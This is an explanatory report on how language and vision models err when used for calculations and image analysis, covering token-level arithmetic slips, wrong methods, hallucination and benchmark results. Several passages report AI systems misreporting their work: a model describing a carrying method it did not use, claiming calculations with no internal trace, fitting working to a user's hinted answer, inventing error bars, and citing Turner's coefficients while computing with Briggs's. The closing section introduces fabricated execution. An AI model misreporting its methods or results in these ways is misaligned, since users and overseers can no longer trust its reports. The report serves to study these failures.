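# Risks of relying on AI for calculations and image analysis

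## What is the difference between calculating an answer and generating one?

Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text or images by sampling from patterns learned in training. People use them to calculate loan payments and structural loads, read meters and forms in photographs, and sharpen blurred pictures. Some of the answers are based on a calculation that a computer carried out or on detail that a camera recorded, but others are based on neither and look the same, as a number with a unit or a confident sentence about a picture.

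### How a calculator or a physics program reaches a result

A calculator follows fixed steps. Take a ball thrown over level ground at 20 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees, and ignore the air. Its range is

R = v² × sin(2θ) / g

where v is the speed, θ the angle and g the pull of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The sine of 90 degrees is 1, so the calculator divides 400 by 9.81 and shows 40.77 metres, today and next year.

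A physics program can calculate the answer without the formula by dividing the flight into short steps. The ball starts with forward and upward speeds of 14.14 metres per second each. For each hundredth of a second, the program moves the ball 0.14 metres forward and reduces its upward speed by 0.098 metres per second. The ball is back at ground level after about 290 steps. Anyone with the program can rerun it, add air resistance, or trace a wrong result to the line that caused it.

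Computer scientists call such a procedure deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The output can still be inexact, because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so even the order of an addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. But the program makes the same error every time, and a programmer can find the cause.

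### How a language model writes a number

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a word fragment or a group of up to three digits. This grouping of digits matters for arithmetic. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token in English averages about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words.

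At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that handle both text and images, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is "The ball lands about 40." and the model gives the token "8" a probability of 70 per cent and "2" a probability of 12 per cent (invented figures). About one time in eight, the reader will get 40.2. The procedure does not require dividing 400 by 9.81.

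A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer. Thinking Machines tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The responses differed because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions inside the model, which affects rounding. When the company's engineers kept that order constant, all 1,000 responses were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan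 et al., 2025) also traces diverging outputs to numerical precision.

Engineers can make a language model repeatable, but if it gets a sum wrong, it will give the same wrong answer every time. The calculator's advantage is that somebody wrote down its steps in advance and could check that they lead to the right answer for any input.

Training can, however, give a language model a working method for arithmetic, not just a store of memorized sums. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, another fixed the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found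 that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of spiral, and proposed that the models add by manipulating those spirals. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) probed LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and judged its handling of simple sums closer to computation than to rote memory. These studies cover fairly small models and mostly easy addition. The methods they describe came from training rather than from a programmer, so there is no specification to check them against.

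### What images and code add

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images as input. Vo divides it into a visual encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model, which writes the answer, and a mechanism that connects the two. Many encoders cut the picture into small squares. In Claude, each square measures 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one visual token, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Pictures above a size limit are shrunk first. A frame 3,840 pixels wide is reduced to 2,576 pixels for recent Claude models and 1,456 for older ones, which would leave a number plate 60 pixels across with about 40 or 23. The model then generates text as it would without a picture, except that the probability of each next token depends on the visual tokens as well as the text.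 It can still write a fluent description when the picture doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

With code execution, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the output goes back to the model. In an example in Google's *Code execution*, a user asks Gemini for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. Gemini writes a short Python program, the program returns 5117, and Gemini puts that number into a sentence. The program does the arithmetic as a calculator would, but the model still chooses the formula and enters the values. Python's sine function expects angles in radians, so a program that gives it the plain number 90 for a 90-degree angle will return the same wrong distance, 36.5 metres, for the ball in the earlier example every time it runs. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes how a model can keep rewriting code that fails to run until it succeeds, but a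 program with the wrong units runs without an error. The model may also not use the tool at all, because Google's *Execute code with the Gemini API* explains that once a developer has switched it on, the model decides when to run code.

An image generator produces pixels, usually from a written request. Diffusion models are one major family of image generators. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fixed process gradually turns real data into noise, and the model learns to reverse it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes a little at each step until a plausible image remains. OpenAI's guide to images and vision gives the example of a request for a cabinet of semi-precious stones, which can produce recognisable amethyst, rose quartz and jade without a reference photograph. The stones look right because the training data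 included similar stones. In AI enhancement, a trained model uses the same ability to make real photographs, including stills from surveillance cameras, sharper or larger by filling in plausible detail.

### Four sources of a number

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the ball with "The ball lands about 40.8 metres away." It could have got that number in four ways. This grouping is the report's own, not an established classification.

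- It may be recalled from training. A throw at 20 metres per second and 45 degrees is the sort of exercise that textbooks like, and the model may simply reproduce the printed answer.
- It may be worked out in text. The model writes the formula, squares 20 and divides by 9.81, and each of those lines is itself generated text that can contain a slip. The reader may never see them, since some models write a long run of hidden "reasoning" tokens before the visible answer.
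- A program that ran may have returned it.
- Or the model invented it: no memory of the answer, no working and no program stood behind it, and a number of about that size fitted the sentence.

The four look identical on the page. An invented answer of 43.6 would have the same single decimal place, unit and "about". An invented answer can also happen to be right, so where a number came from doesn't determine whether it is correct.

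The boundaries between the listed categories are not always clear. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers could see one internal step for "Dallas is in Texas" and another for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas concept for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was combining two recalled facts rather than reciting a stored reply. A model can also do arithmetic such as 36 + 59 without writing any steps. This report groups that with working in text because no outside program checks the answer.

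The same study found some direct evidence that the model sometimes invents its working. When researchers gave it a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, it went through an internal step that matched its written working. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, and they found no trace of one. The missing trace is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof, because their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, even on short prompts.

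### Four sources of a visual claim

A similar distinction applies to claims about pictures. For example, someone might upload a photograph of the throw, and the model might reply that the ball has red stitching.

The model may have read the stitching from the pixels, or the ball may be only a white smudge and the model may have inferred the stitching from a catcher's mitt in the frame, since baseballs have red stitching. People make such inferences all the time and are usually right. But the model's sentence doesn't mention whether the ball was a smudge, so a reader can't tell whether the stitching was seen or inferred.

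A generative tool may also have drawn in the stitching. If someone enhanced the photograph first, the red thread may be visible in the result, and a model or a person can read it correctly from pixels that no camera recorded. The model may also have described the stitching without receiving an image, perhaps because the upload failed. A confident description of an image that was never supplied is called a mirage.

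### Ground truth, prior and hallucination

Ground truth is the independently established correct answer used to judge an output. For the ball as the exercise describes it, the ground truth is 40.77 metres. For a real ball on a real field, it is the measured distance, which will be shorter because air slows the ball. An answer can match one ground truth but not the other, so it helps to say which is meant.

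A prior is what a model expects before it processes a particular input. For example, the prior that baseballs have red stitching is wrong for a practice ball with blue seams. Models have priors about numbers too. If the throw took place on the Moon, where gravity is about 1.62 metres per second squared, the right answer would be roughly 247 metres, but a model that relied on the familiar exercise would still give 40.8.

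A hallucination is output that a system states as fact although neither the input nor the world supports it, though definitions vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, written largely at OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods, and note that others use it for anything without a basis in the training data or the prompt. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) stresses that a hallucination differs from a lie because nobody intends to deceive. In one example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, was asked in May 2025 for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

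Researchers disagree about why language models hallucinate. Shao holds that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues answer, in effect, that people also produce one word at a time, and that their own analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction. They attribute hallucinations to fitting a model to the patterns of language, since some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it can learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. Later training can reduce such errors, but most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well learns to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a harsher result by Xu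 and colleagues (2024), who define hallucination as a mismatch with a ground-truth function and prove that no language model can avoid it on every input. The proof doesn't establish how often models hallucinate on any particular kind of question, which someone asking how far a ball flies would need to know.

### Why people rely on these systems anyway

People have good reasons to rely on AI for calculations and image analysis. As of 2026, the best models can solve very hard mathematics problems, and those with a code tool often run a program without being told to. A user can ask a question in plain words without knowing that a range formula exists. Google reports that its Gemini 3 Flash model detects when a detail in a picture, such as a distant gauge, is too small to read, and writes code to crop and enlarge that part.

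Models can also decline to answer. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline by default but is suppressed when the subject is familiar. The model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". The circuit sometimes misfires, typically when the name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. Reliability also depends heavily on the subject. Shao cites a study of scientific topics with a broad and settled consensus, in which only 0.6 per cent of ChatGPT's references were fabricated.

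Distrusting every output would therefore mean discarding many correct answers. Users can largely judge whether to trust a number or a visual claim by its source. Google's developer interface labels the model's prose, its code and the program's result separately, but someone who copies only the final sentence into an email loses those labels.

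## How does a language model get a calculation wrong?

A calculation can go wrong through an arithmetic slip or a wrong method. A 15 per cent tip on a bill of 48 pounds is 7.20 pounds. Someone who works it out as 7.40 has made an arithmetic slip, while someone who divides 48 by 15 and leaves 3.20 has done the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong method. Language models make both kinds of error. Code execution prevents most arithmetic slips but does much less to prevent wrong methods.

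### Adding two long numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), all at Google, tested language models on adding two whole numbers, one of the simplest calculations that takes several steps. They drew 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, giving 10,000 sums per model, and used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models were consumer products from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers marked generously, counting a reply with several numbers as correct if any one of them was right.

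The accuracy of every model without a code tool fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Although few people need to add numbers that long, addition is simple enough that the researchers could work out what caused most of the wrong answers. Two faults, misalignment and close-carry errors, accounted for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

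In school addition, units go under units and tens under tens. A misaligned sum has one of the numbers shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, and a shift produces something quite different:

| What moves | Resulting sum |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 555555 + 123456 = 679011 |
| Second number, one place left | 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115 |
| Second number, two places left | 555555 + 12345600 = 12901155 |
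| First number, one place left | 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006 |
| First number, two places left | 55555500 + 123456 = 55678956 |

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, with shifts of up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002 per cent of the time, so coincidence can't explain the thousands of matches they found.

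Tokenization seems to be part of the cause. GPT-5 splits a long number into three-digit tokens from the left, with a shorter token at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three, so 5555555 becomes 555, 555 and 5. It was clearly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to group digits the same way, most often shifted a number by exactly three places, the width of one full token. The Gemini models, which seem to read each digit as its own token, typically shifted a number by one place. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so mixed token lengths can't be the only cause. Longer tokens may even help, as long as no short one is left at the end.

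A close-carry error happens in a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10, on either side of the point where a 1 must be carried. In 34 + 25, the units add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 59, but a model that carries anyway will start its answer with a 6. In 34 + 26, the units add up to 10, so the answer is 60, but a model that misses the carry will start with a 5. A child avoids this problem by starting on the right, but a language model writes the leftmost digits first, so it has to determine whether there is a carry before it has written the columns that the carry comes from.

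Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carrying errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers they were adding. Misaligned sums are much easier to spot because a shift makes nearly every digit wrong, while a missed carry usually changes only a digit or so.

### How small slips add up

Bie and colleagues proposed a simple account of close carries. Suppose that a model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. If the sum contains n close carries, the chance of a fully correct answer is

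(1 − p)ⁿ

The number n grows with the length of the sum. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so about 19 in 100 random columns are close carries. A carry from the right doesn't change this count, because the borderline pairs are then the nine that add up to 8 and the ten that add up to 9. The researchers put the figure at roughly 20 per cent.

For example, a model with p = 0.01 would get one in 100 close carries wrong. A sum of two 20-digit numbers has 3.8 close carries on average, so the model would get about 96% of these sums right (0.99^3.8 ≈ 0.96). A sum of two 100-digit numbers has 19 on average, so the model would get about 83% right (0.99^19 ≈ 0.83), or about one in six wrong.

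To test this explanation, the researchers picked sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts often closely matched the prediction, most of all for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Several other models did better than predicted on the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

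The same formula roughly describes any long chain of written steps, such as a repayment schedule that a chatbot works out month by month. It holds only if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them later, so a model that rechecks its own working can be more accurate than the formula predicts.

One configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, avoided most of these errors. It usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition. It still gave some wrong answers, either because it didn't run a program or because it miscopied the program's correct result into its answer.

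Bie and colleagues don't regard this as a full solution. They argue that fixing weaknesses one at a time, as people discover them, won't produce a reliable general-purpose system, because nobody can list the weaknesses in advance. Someone who only needs the sum just needs the program to run and the result to be copied correctly. The argument applies more strongly to choosing a method, where there is often no ready-made tool to call.

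### Multiplying

Newer models still have trouble with multiplication, though the best can handle much harder problems than earlier models could. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, April 2026) measured how accuracy falls as multiplication gets harder. It measured difficulty by arithmetic load, C, which is the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of those digits that aren't zero. Zeros lower the load because they leave less to calculate. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64, and two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100.

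For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of 2026, with problems typed as ordinary numerals, the curve they fitted to the results is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1614 × C − 11.08))

For two three-digit numbers without zeros (C = 36), the curve gives about a 99 per cent chance of a correct answer. The chance falls to 68 per cent for two four-digit numbers and less than 1 per cent for two five-digit numbers. The curve is a fairly rough summary of the data, but the drop is steep. A user who gets correct answers to a few multiplications of three-digit numbers and then relies on the model for five-digit ones would be badly misled. Half the answers were wrong at a load of about 53 for GPT-4o, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for xAI's Grok 4.20.

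Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only at around 360, the load of 1632178320 × 5683473970. It took more than an hour for each type of input, while the other models took minutes, and it wrote at least ten times as many tokens. Bie and colleagues had doubted that larger models alone would fix the problem with addition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests that a lot of extra computation can greatly reduce errors in multiplication, though they return once the numbers are long enough.

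The researchers also gave the models the same problems as pictures and, where possible, as sound recordings. In separate checks, the models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, even in conditions where they often got the product wrong. A chatbot that copies two figures correctly from a photographed invoice may therefore still multiply them incorrectly.

Training a model on a textbook procedure made it less accurate. Balter and colleagues gave separate versions of two open Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, extra training on about 1,000 worked examples of one method: long multiplication, splitting a number into parts, or rounding and then correcting. Across 432 comparisons with the smaller original model, the training corrected one wrong answer and made 113 right answers wrong. Some of the wrong answers left out a partial product. For 47 × 36,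 that would mean calculating 40 × 36 = 1440 but not adding 7 × 36 = 252.

In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day looked at what models' wrong answers to multiplications have in common. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Each prompt was just the two numbers and an equals sign, and the model could write at most ten tokens, which left hardly any room for working. Accuracy ranged from 25.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

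The wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent by chance. For 99 × 55 = 5445, an error in the tens digit would much more likely give 5425 or 5465 than 5435. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern, so it isn't general, and all five models are far smaller than the ones behind the main commercial chatbots. But the example shows that a rough estimate can miss such errors, since 100 × 55 = 5500 wouldn't reveal that 5465 is wrong.

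### Asking the model how it got the answer

One might expect a model that handles a number's size and its exact digits separately to give some answers that are roughly right but wrong in one digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as described earlier, handled size and digits separately when it added 36 and 59, but when asked how it did the sum, it described carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that this mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic without them.

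The mismatch can also affect a calculation that the model writes out in full. When the researchers added a hint about the answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that led to it. A user who writes "I think it's about 250, can you check?" may be giving such a hint, and the working can appear to confirm the guess even if it is wrong.

A written derivation is still useful because a reader can check whether each line follows from the one before. But this check doesn't show how the model arrived at its number.

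### A wrong method: the path of comet 3I

Comet 3I/ATLAS, discovered in July 2025, is the third known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. In *Comet 3I trajectory according to Google AI*, a British Astronomical Association forum post apparently from Christmas 2025, Leadbeater described asking Google's AI how far from the Sun the comet would have passed without gravity. Astronomers call this distance the impact parameter, b.

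The AI correctly gave the comet's actual closest distance to the Sun, the perihelion distance q, as 1.36 AU (one AU is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun). It gave 1.05 AU for the path without gravity, which would mean the Sun's gravity had kept the comet further away.

Two laws of mechanics show that this is impossible. A long way out, the comet travels at a speed v∞ along a line that would miss the Sun by the distance b. At its closest point it travels at a speed v_q, at right angles to the line to the Sun, at the distance q. The Sun's pull always points towards the Sun, so it can't change the comet's angular momentum, and

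b × v∞ = q × v_q

Conservation of energy gives the speed at the closest point, where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Sun:

v_q² = v∞² + 2GM/q

The comet speeds up as it falls towards the Sun, so v_q is larger than v∞. The first equation then makes b larger than q, whatever the comet's speed.

To get a number, astronomers use the eccentricity e, which describes the shape of the orbit and is greater than 1 for a visitor that will not return. For such an orbit e = 1 + q × v∞²/(GM). Dividing the energy equation by v∞² and substituting e gives

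v_q²/v∞² = 1 + 2/(e − 1) = (e + 1)/(e − 1)

and therefore

b = q × √((e + 1)/(e − 1))

*Upper Limit on the Non-Gravitational Acceleration* (2025), a study of the comet's motion, gives q = 1.3563 AU and e = 6.1386. *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) gives almost the same eccentricity, 6.137. With the first pair of values, b = 1.3563 × √(7.1386/5.1386) = 1.60 AU. Gravity therefore pulled the comet about 0.24 AU closer to the Sun, but the AI's figures imply that gravity pushed it about 0.31 AU further out. Turning the fraction in the formula upside down would give 1.15 AU, so that mistake doesn't explain the AI's 1.05 AU.

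Another forum member, Nick James, checked the result a different way. He took the comet's position and velocity in 1900 from Horizons, an online service of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and extended the path in a straight line. He also got 1.60 AU.

When Leadbeater asked how gravity would affect the perihelion distance, the AI correctly answered that gravity would reduce it, but the same conversation included a number that contradicts this rule. He then asked whether 1.36 AU was closer than 1.05 AU. The AI admitted the mistake but didn't offer a new figure. It gave 1.60 AU only when he asked why it had been wrong, and said it had confused b with another quantity of about the same value. Given Anthropic's findings, there is little reason to believe this explanation. Leadbeater wasn't sure whether the AI had calculated the 1.60 or copied it from somewhere.

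This case shows that an error in method can go uncorrected even when the conversation contains everything needed to refute it. It is one user's experience with one product, so it doesn't establish how often such errors happen.

### Missing variables and mixed parameters

Early chatbots often failed before any calculation started, because they couldn't reproduce the formula. In February 2023 Brumfiel (2023), in *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, had specialists review ChatGPT's attempts at the rocket equation. In standard notation it reads

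Δv = v_e × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v_e the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without fuel. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second and a rocket that weighs five times as much with fuel as without, the gain is 3 × ln 5, or about 4.8 kilometres per second. Tiera Fletcher, a rocket scientist, found that ChatGPT's equation left out too many variables to work. Paulo Lozano of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed about half a dozen of its rocketry results and judged them a fail. ChatGPT also produced several versions of the equation, some better than others. OpenAI released an upgrade that week, but NPR still found errors in important equations in a quick retest.

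Strong models now handle standard formulas far better than in that test. Their errors now occur when the formula is right but something else in the calculation is wrong. In autumn 2025, seven first-year doctoral students at the University of Arizona each tried to complete an original research project on galaxies with the help of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

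One student wanted to add a passing clump of dark matter to a simulation. The program ran but kept producing physically impossible results, and ChatGPT and Gemini couldn't find the cause. The student eventually traced the problem partly to the code for the Milky Way's gravity, in which the language models had combined parameters from two different papers. Each value may well have been sensible in its own paper, but researchers fit these parameters together, so a value from one paper can be inconsistent with a value from another. The student fixed the simulation by making the parameters consistent and rewriting the description of the dark-matter clump in a form that the simulation package could use.

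When students in the class asked for the error bars on published measurements, the models often invented them by taking 10 per cent of the measured value. Someone who puts these numbers into a correct statistical formula will get a precise result for how well two measurements agree, but that result will depend on made-up uncertainties.

The models also caught errors. When one student uploaded a plot of the energy and angular momentum of a triple star system, ChatGPT identified the changes as unphysical and pointed to a wrong equation in the code. About half the students thought the models had saved them time. With seven students and several models, the experiment is too small to give reliable error rates, but it shows what a method error looks like in real work. In the dark-matter case, impossible results revealed the error, but an error that shifted the answer by a believable amount would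 have been harder to find.

### Choosing a formula for a patient

Medical calculations often directly inform treatment decisions, including drug doses. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) graded models' medical calculations stage by stage instead of marking only the final number. Its error types include using a formula that doesn't suit the patient, inventing or omitting terms in a formula, and calculating without a necessary input, such as the patient's weight.

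The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which doctors use to adjust drug doses to a patient's kidney function, shows how little it takes. It estimates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clear of creatinine, a waste product, per minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

A language model can do the arithmetic correctly and still get a calculation wrong by leaving out part of the formula. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, which estimates kidney function, multiplies the result by 0.85 for women. For a 70-year-old woman who weighs 65 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, the result is 52.7 millilitres per minute before that step and 44.8 after it. Some drugs are given at a lower dose when the result is below 50, and a model that omits the factor would wrongly place her above that threshold.

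The people who write a test can also get the method wrong. *From Scores to Steps* calls it a mistake to use the Cockcroft–Gault formula instead of the newer CKD-EPI for a patient with acute kidney injury. But both formulas assume a steady creatinine level, which is usually changing in acute kidney injury, so a kidney specialist would distrust either result.

In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025), errors with formulas and rules were typically the largest group when models had no worked examples to follow. Others came from misreading the patient's record, from arithmetic, or from problems such as unit conversion. Supplying medical knowledge in the prompt and giving the models extra training greatly reduced the formula errors. But this category includes both recalling a formula incorrectly and misapplying it, so it doesn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

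### AtmosCoder-Bench

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) describes AtmosCoder-Bench, a test designed to separate errors in arithmetic from errors in method. It consists of 436 problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and the environment. The model receives only the text of a problem and must write a Python program that solves it. A computer runs the program, and the result counts as correct if it is within 5 per cent of the reference answer. Since the computer does the arithmetic, most wrong results must come from the program's formula, inputs, units or logic.

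Scores ranged from 41.1 per cent for Qwen-2.5-72B, an older open model, to 97.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on. Changing the numbers in a problem or rewording it hardly affected accuracy. This suggests the models had not simply memorized the textbook answers, although the researchers don't claim to have ruled out that familiarity with the problems helped.

Some models also answered in ordinary text instead of code. For models that could write working code, accuracy on the main set differed by no more than about 3 percentage points between the two methods. So arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle for textbook problems of this kind.

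Code did help with calculations that need repetition. For example, the size of a fine airborne particle can depend on a correction that itself depends on the size. The usual approach is to guess a size, work out the correction, use it to get a better size, and repeat until the number stops changing. A program can do as many rounds as needed, but answers in text often stopped after one or only mentioned that more were necessary.

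The problems that remained hard often involved long chains of steps with mixed units, or substances whose total amount had to stay constant across a network of reactions. The models could often write down the right rule but didn't follow it. They also answered questions similar to the ones asked, for example by giving the amplitude of a wave (the distance from the middle to the peak) when the problem asked for the distance from trough to peak, which is twice as large.

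When a textbook gave no solution, the reference answer was one that three models from different developers agreed on and a person then checked. This is a weakness because models can share a mistake, as the researchers acknowledge and their results on altered problems confirm.

### Why multiple-choice scores are too high

Many published test scores come from multiple-choice questions. Ran and colleagues gave models 670 such questions from an earlier test in the same field, with and without the four options. Without the options, the models had to compute the answer with a program.

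| Model | Correct with four options | Correct when computing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% |

Part of the difference is luck, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The standard correction for a score p is (p − ¼)/(1 − ¼), which reduces Gemini's 94.5 per cent to 92.7. The researchers also relaxed the marking of computed answers to accept anything within 20 per cent of the reference value. This raised Gemini's score to 61.9 per cent, still about 31 points lower. Across the six models with scores in both formats, the corrected gap was between 20 and 39 points.

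Some of the answer keys in the earlier test were also faulty, which lowered the scores for computed answers much more than those for multiple choice. When the researchers removed the affected questions, a gap of 12 to 27 points remained. They therefore estimate that, overall, multiple choice inflates accuracy by 12 to 39 points. The faulty keys are also one reason the computed scores in the table are so much lower than those on AtmosCoder-Bench. For the weakest models, trouble writing code may account for part of the gap.

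Multiple-choice options help a model reach the right answer despite a wrong calculation. In their responses, models often worked out a wrong value and then picked the closest option, and in the clearest cases they wrote that their own value wasn't listed. A person with a real question has no options to give the model, so they get the wrong value.

### Problems with one altered condition

The researchers also built what they call trap problems by changing one condition in a problem that models could solve, so that the usual method no longer worked. For instance, the ball from the earlier example lands 40.8 metres away on level ground. Thrown the same way from a roof 10 metres high, it lands about 49.1 metres away because it has more time to fly. A model that uses the level-ground formula for the roof problem will give 40.8.

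Before running the tests, Ran and colleagues calculated the number that the familiar but invalid method would give for each trap. Several models returned exactly those numbers. This is good evidence that the models had used the invalid method, since a random error would rarely match the predicted number.

The weakest of the nine configurations failed 36 per cent of the traps whose original problems it could solve, and the strongest failed 3 per cent. The hardest traps pushed an approximation beyond the range in which it holds, and the configurations together solved only 42 per cent of these. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave the predicted wrong answer. Switching on reasoning reduced every model's failures but didn't eliminate them.

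The 3 per cent figure suggests that the best models now detect most changes of this kind, at least in self-contained textbook problems with a single correct answer. In practice, a user may not know that an unusual condition matters and may leave it out of the question.

### The smoke-plume problem

Nearly all the models failed a problem about how emissions from a factory called the Dogpatch Skunk Works spread downwind on a totally overcast night. The standard approach, the Gaussian plume model, treats the smoke as a cloud that is densest in the middle and thins towards the edges along a bell curve. Two numbers, σ_y and σ_z, describe how far the cloud has spread sideways and vertically. Engineers get them from published tables or formulas that depend on the distance from the source and on how turbulent the air is. Published versions give different values, and the problem specifies the Pasquill–Gifford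 coefficients as given by Turner.

Sixteen model configurations attempted the problem three times each, and only 2 of the 48 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 with reasoning named the required method, Turner's coefficients, but its program used Briggs's coefficients instead. The rest of its solution was correct. A reader who checked only the named method would have marked the solution correct.

Other models made mistakes earlier in the calculation. DeepSeek-V4-pro classed the air as stable when it should have been neutral. Assuming stable air is a reasonable rule of thumb at night, but clouds keep the ground from cooling, so the standard scheme classes the air as neutral under a fully overcast sky.

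Qwen-3.5-397B altered the formula itself. For neutral air, Briggs gives the sideways spread at a distance of x metres as

σ_y = 0.08x / √(1 + 0.0001x)

The model kept the 0.08 but calculated 0.08 × x^0.90 instead. One kilometre downwind, the correct formula gives a σ_y of about 76 metres and the altered one about 40. The plume model's centre-line concentration is inversely proportional to σ_y, so this change alone would nearly double the predicted pollution there.

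Ran and colleagues chose the plume problem as an illustration because its failures were instructive, and they left it out of their statistics on the hardest cases. It therefore doesn't indicate how often a strong model names one method and uses another. They could see the substitution because the test required the program as well as the answer. Someone who received only the final concentration and a sentence naming Turner's coefficients would have had no sign of the substitution.

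## When does a model report a calculation it never ran?

In the smoke-plume problem, GPT-5.5 used one method and reported another. This was common. Ran and colleagues counted 23 answers that used Briggs's equations, and 21 of them attributed the coefficients to Turner. Those models had done a calculation, but a model can also report a program run, a simulation or a measurement that never took place, which is known as fabricated execution.

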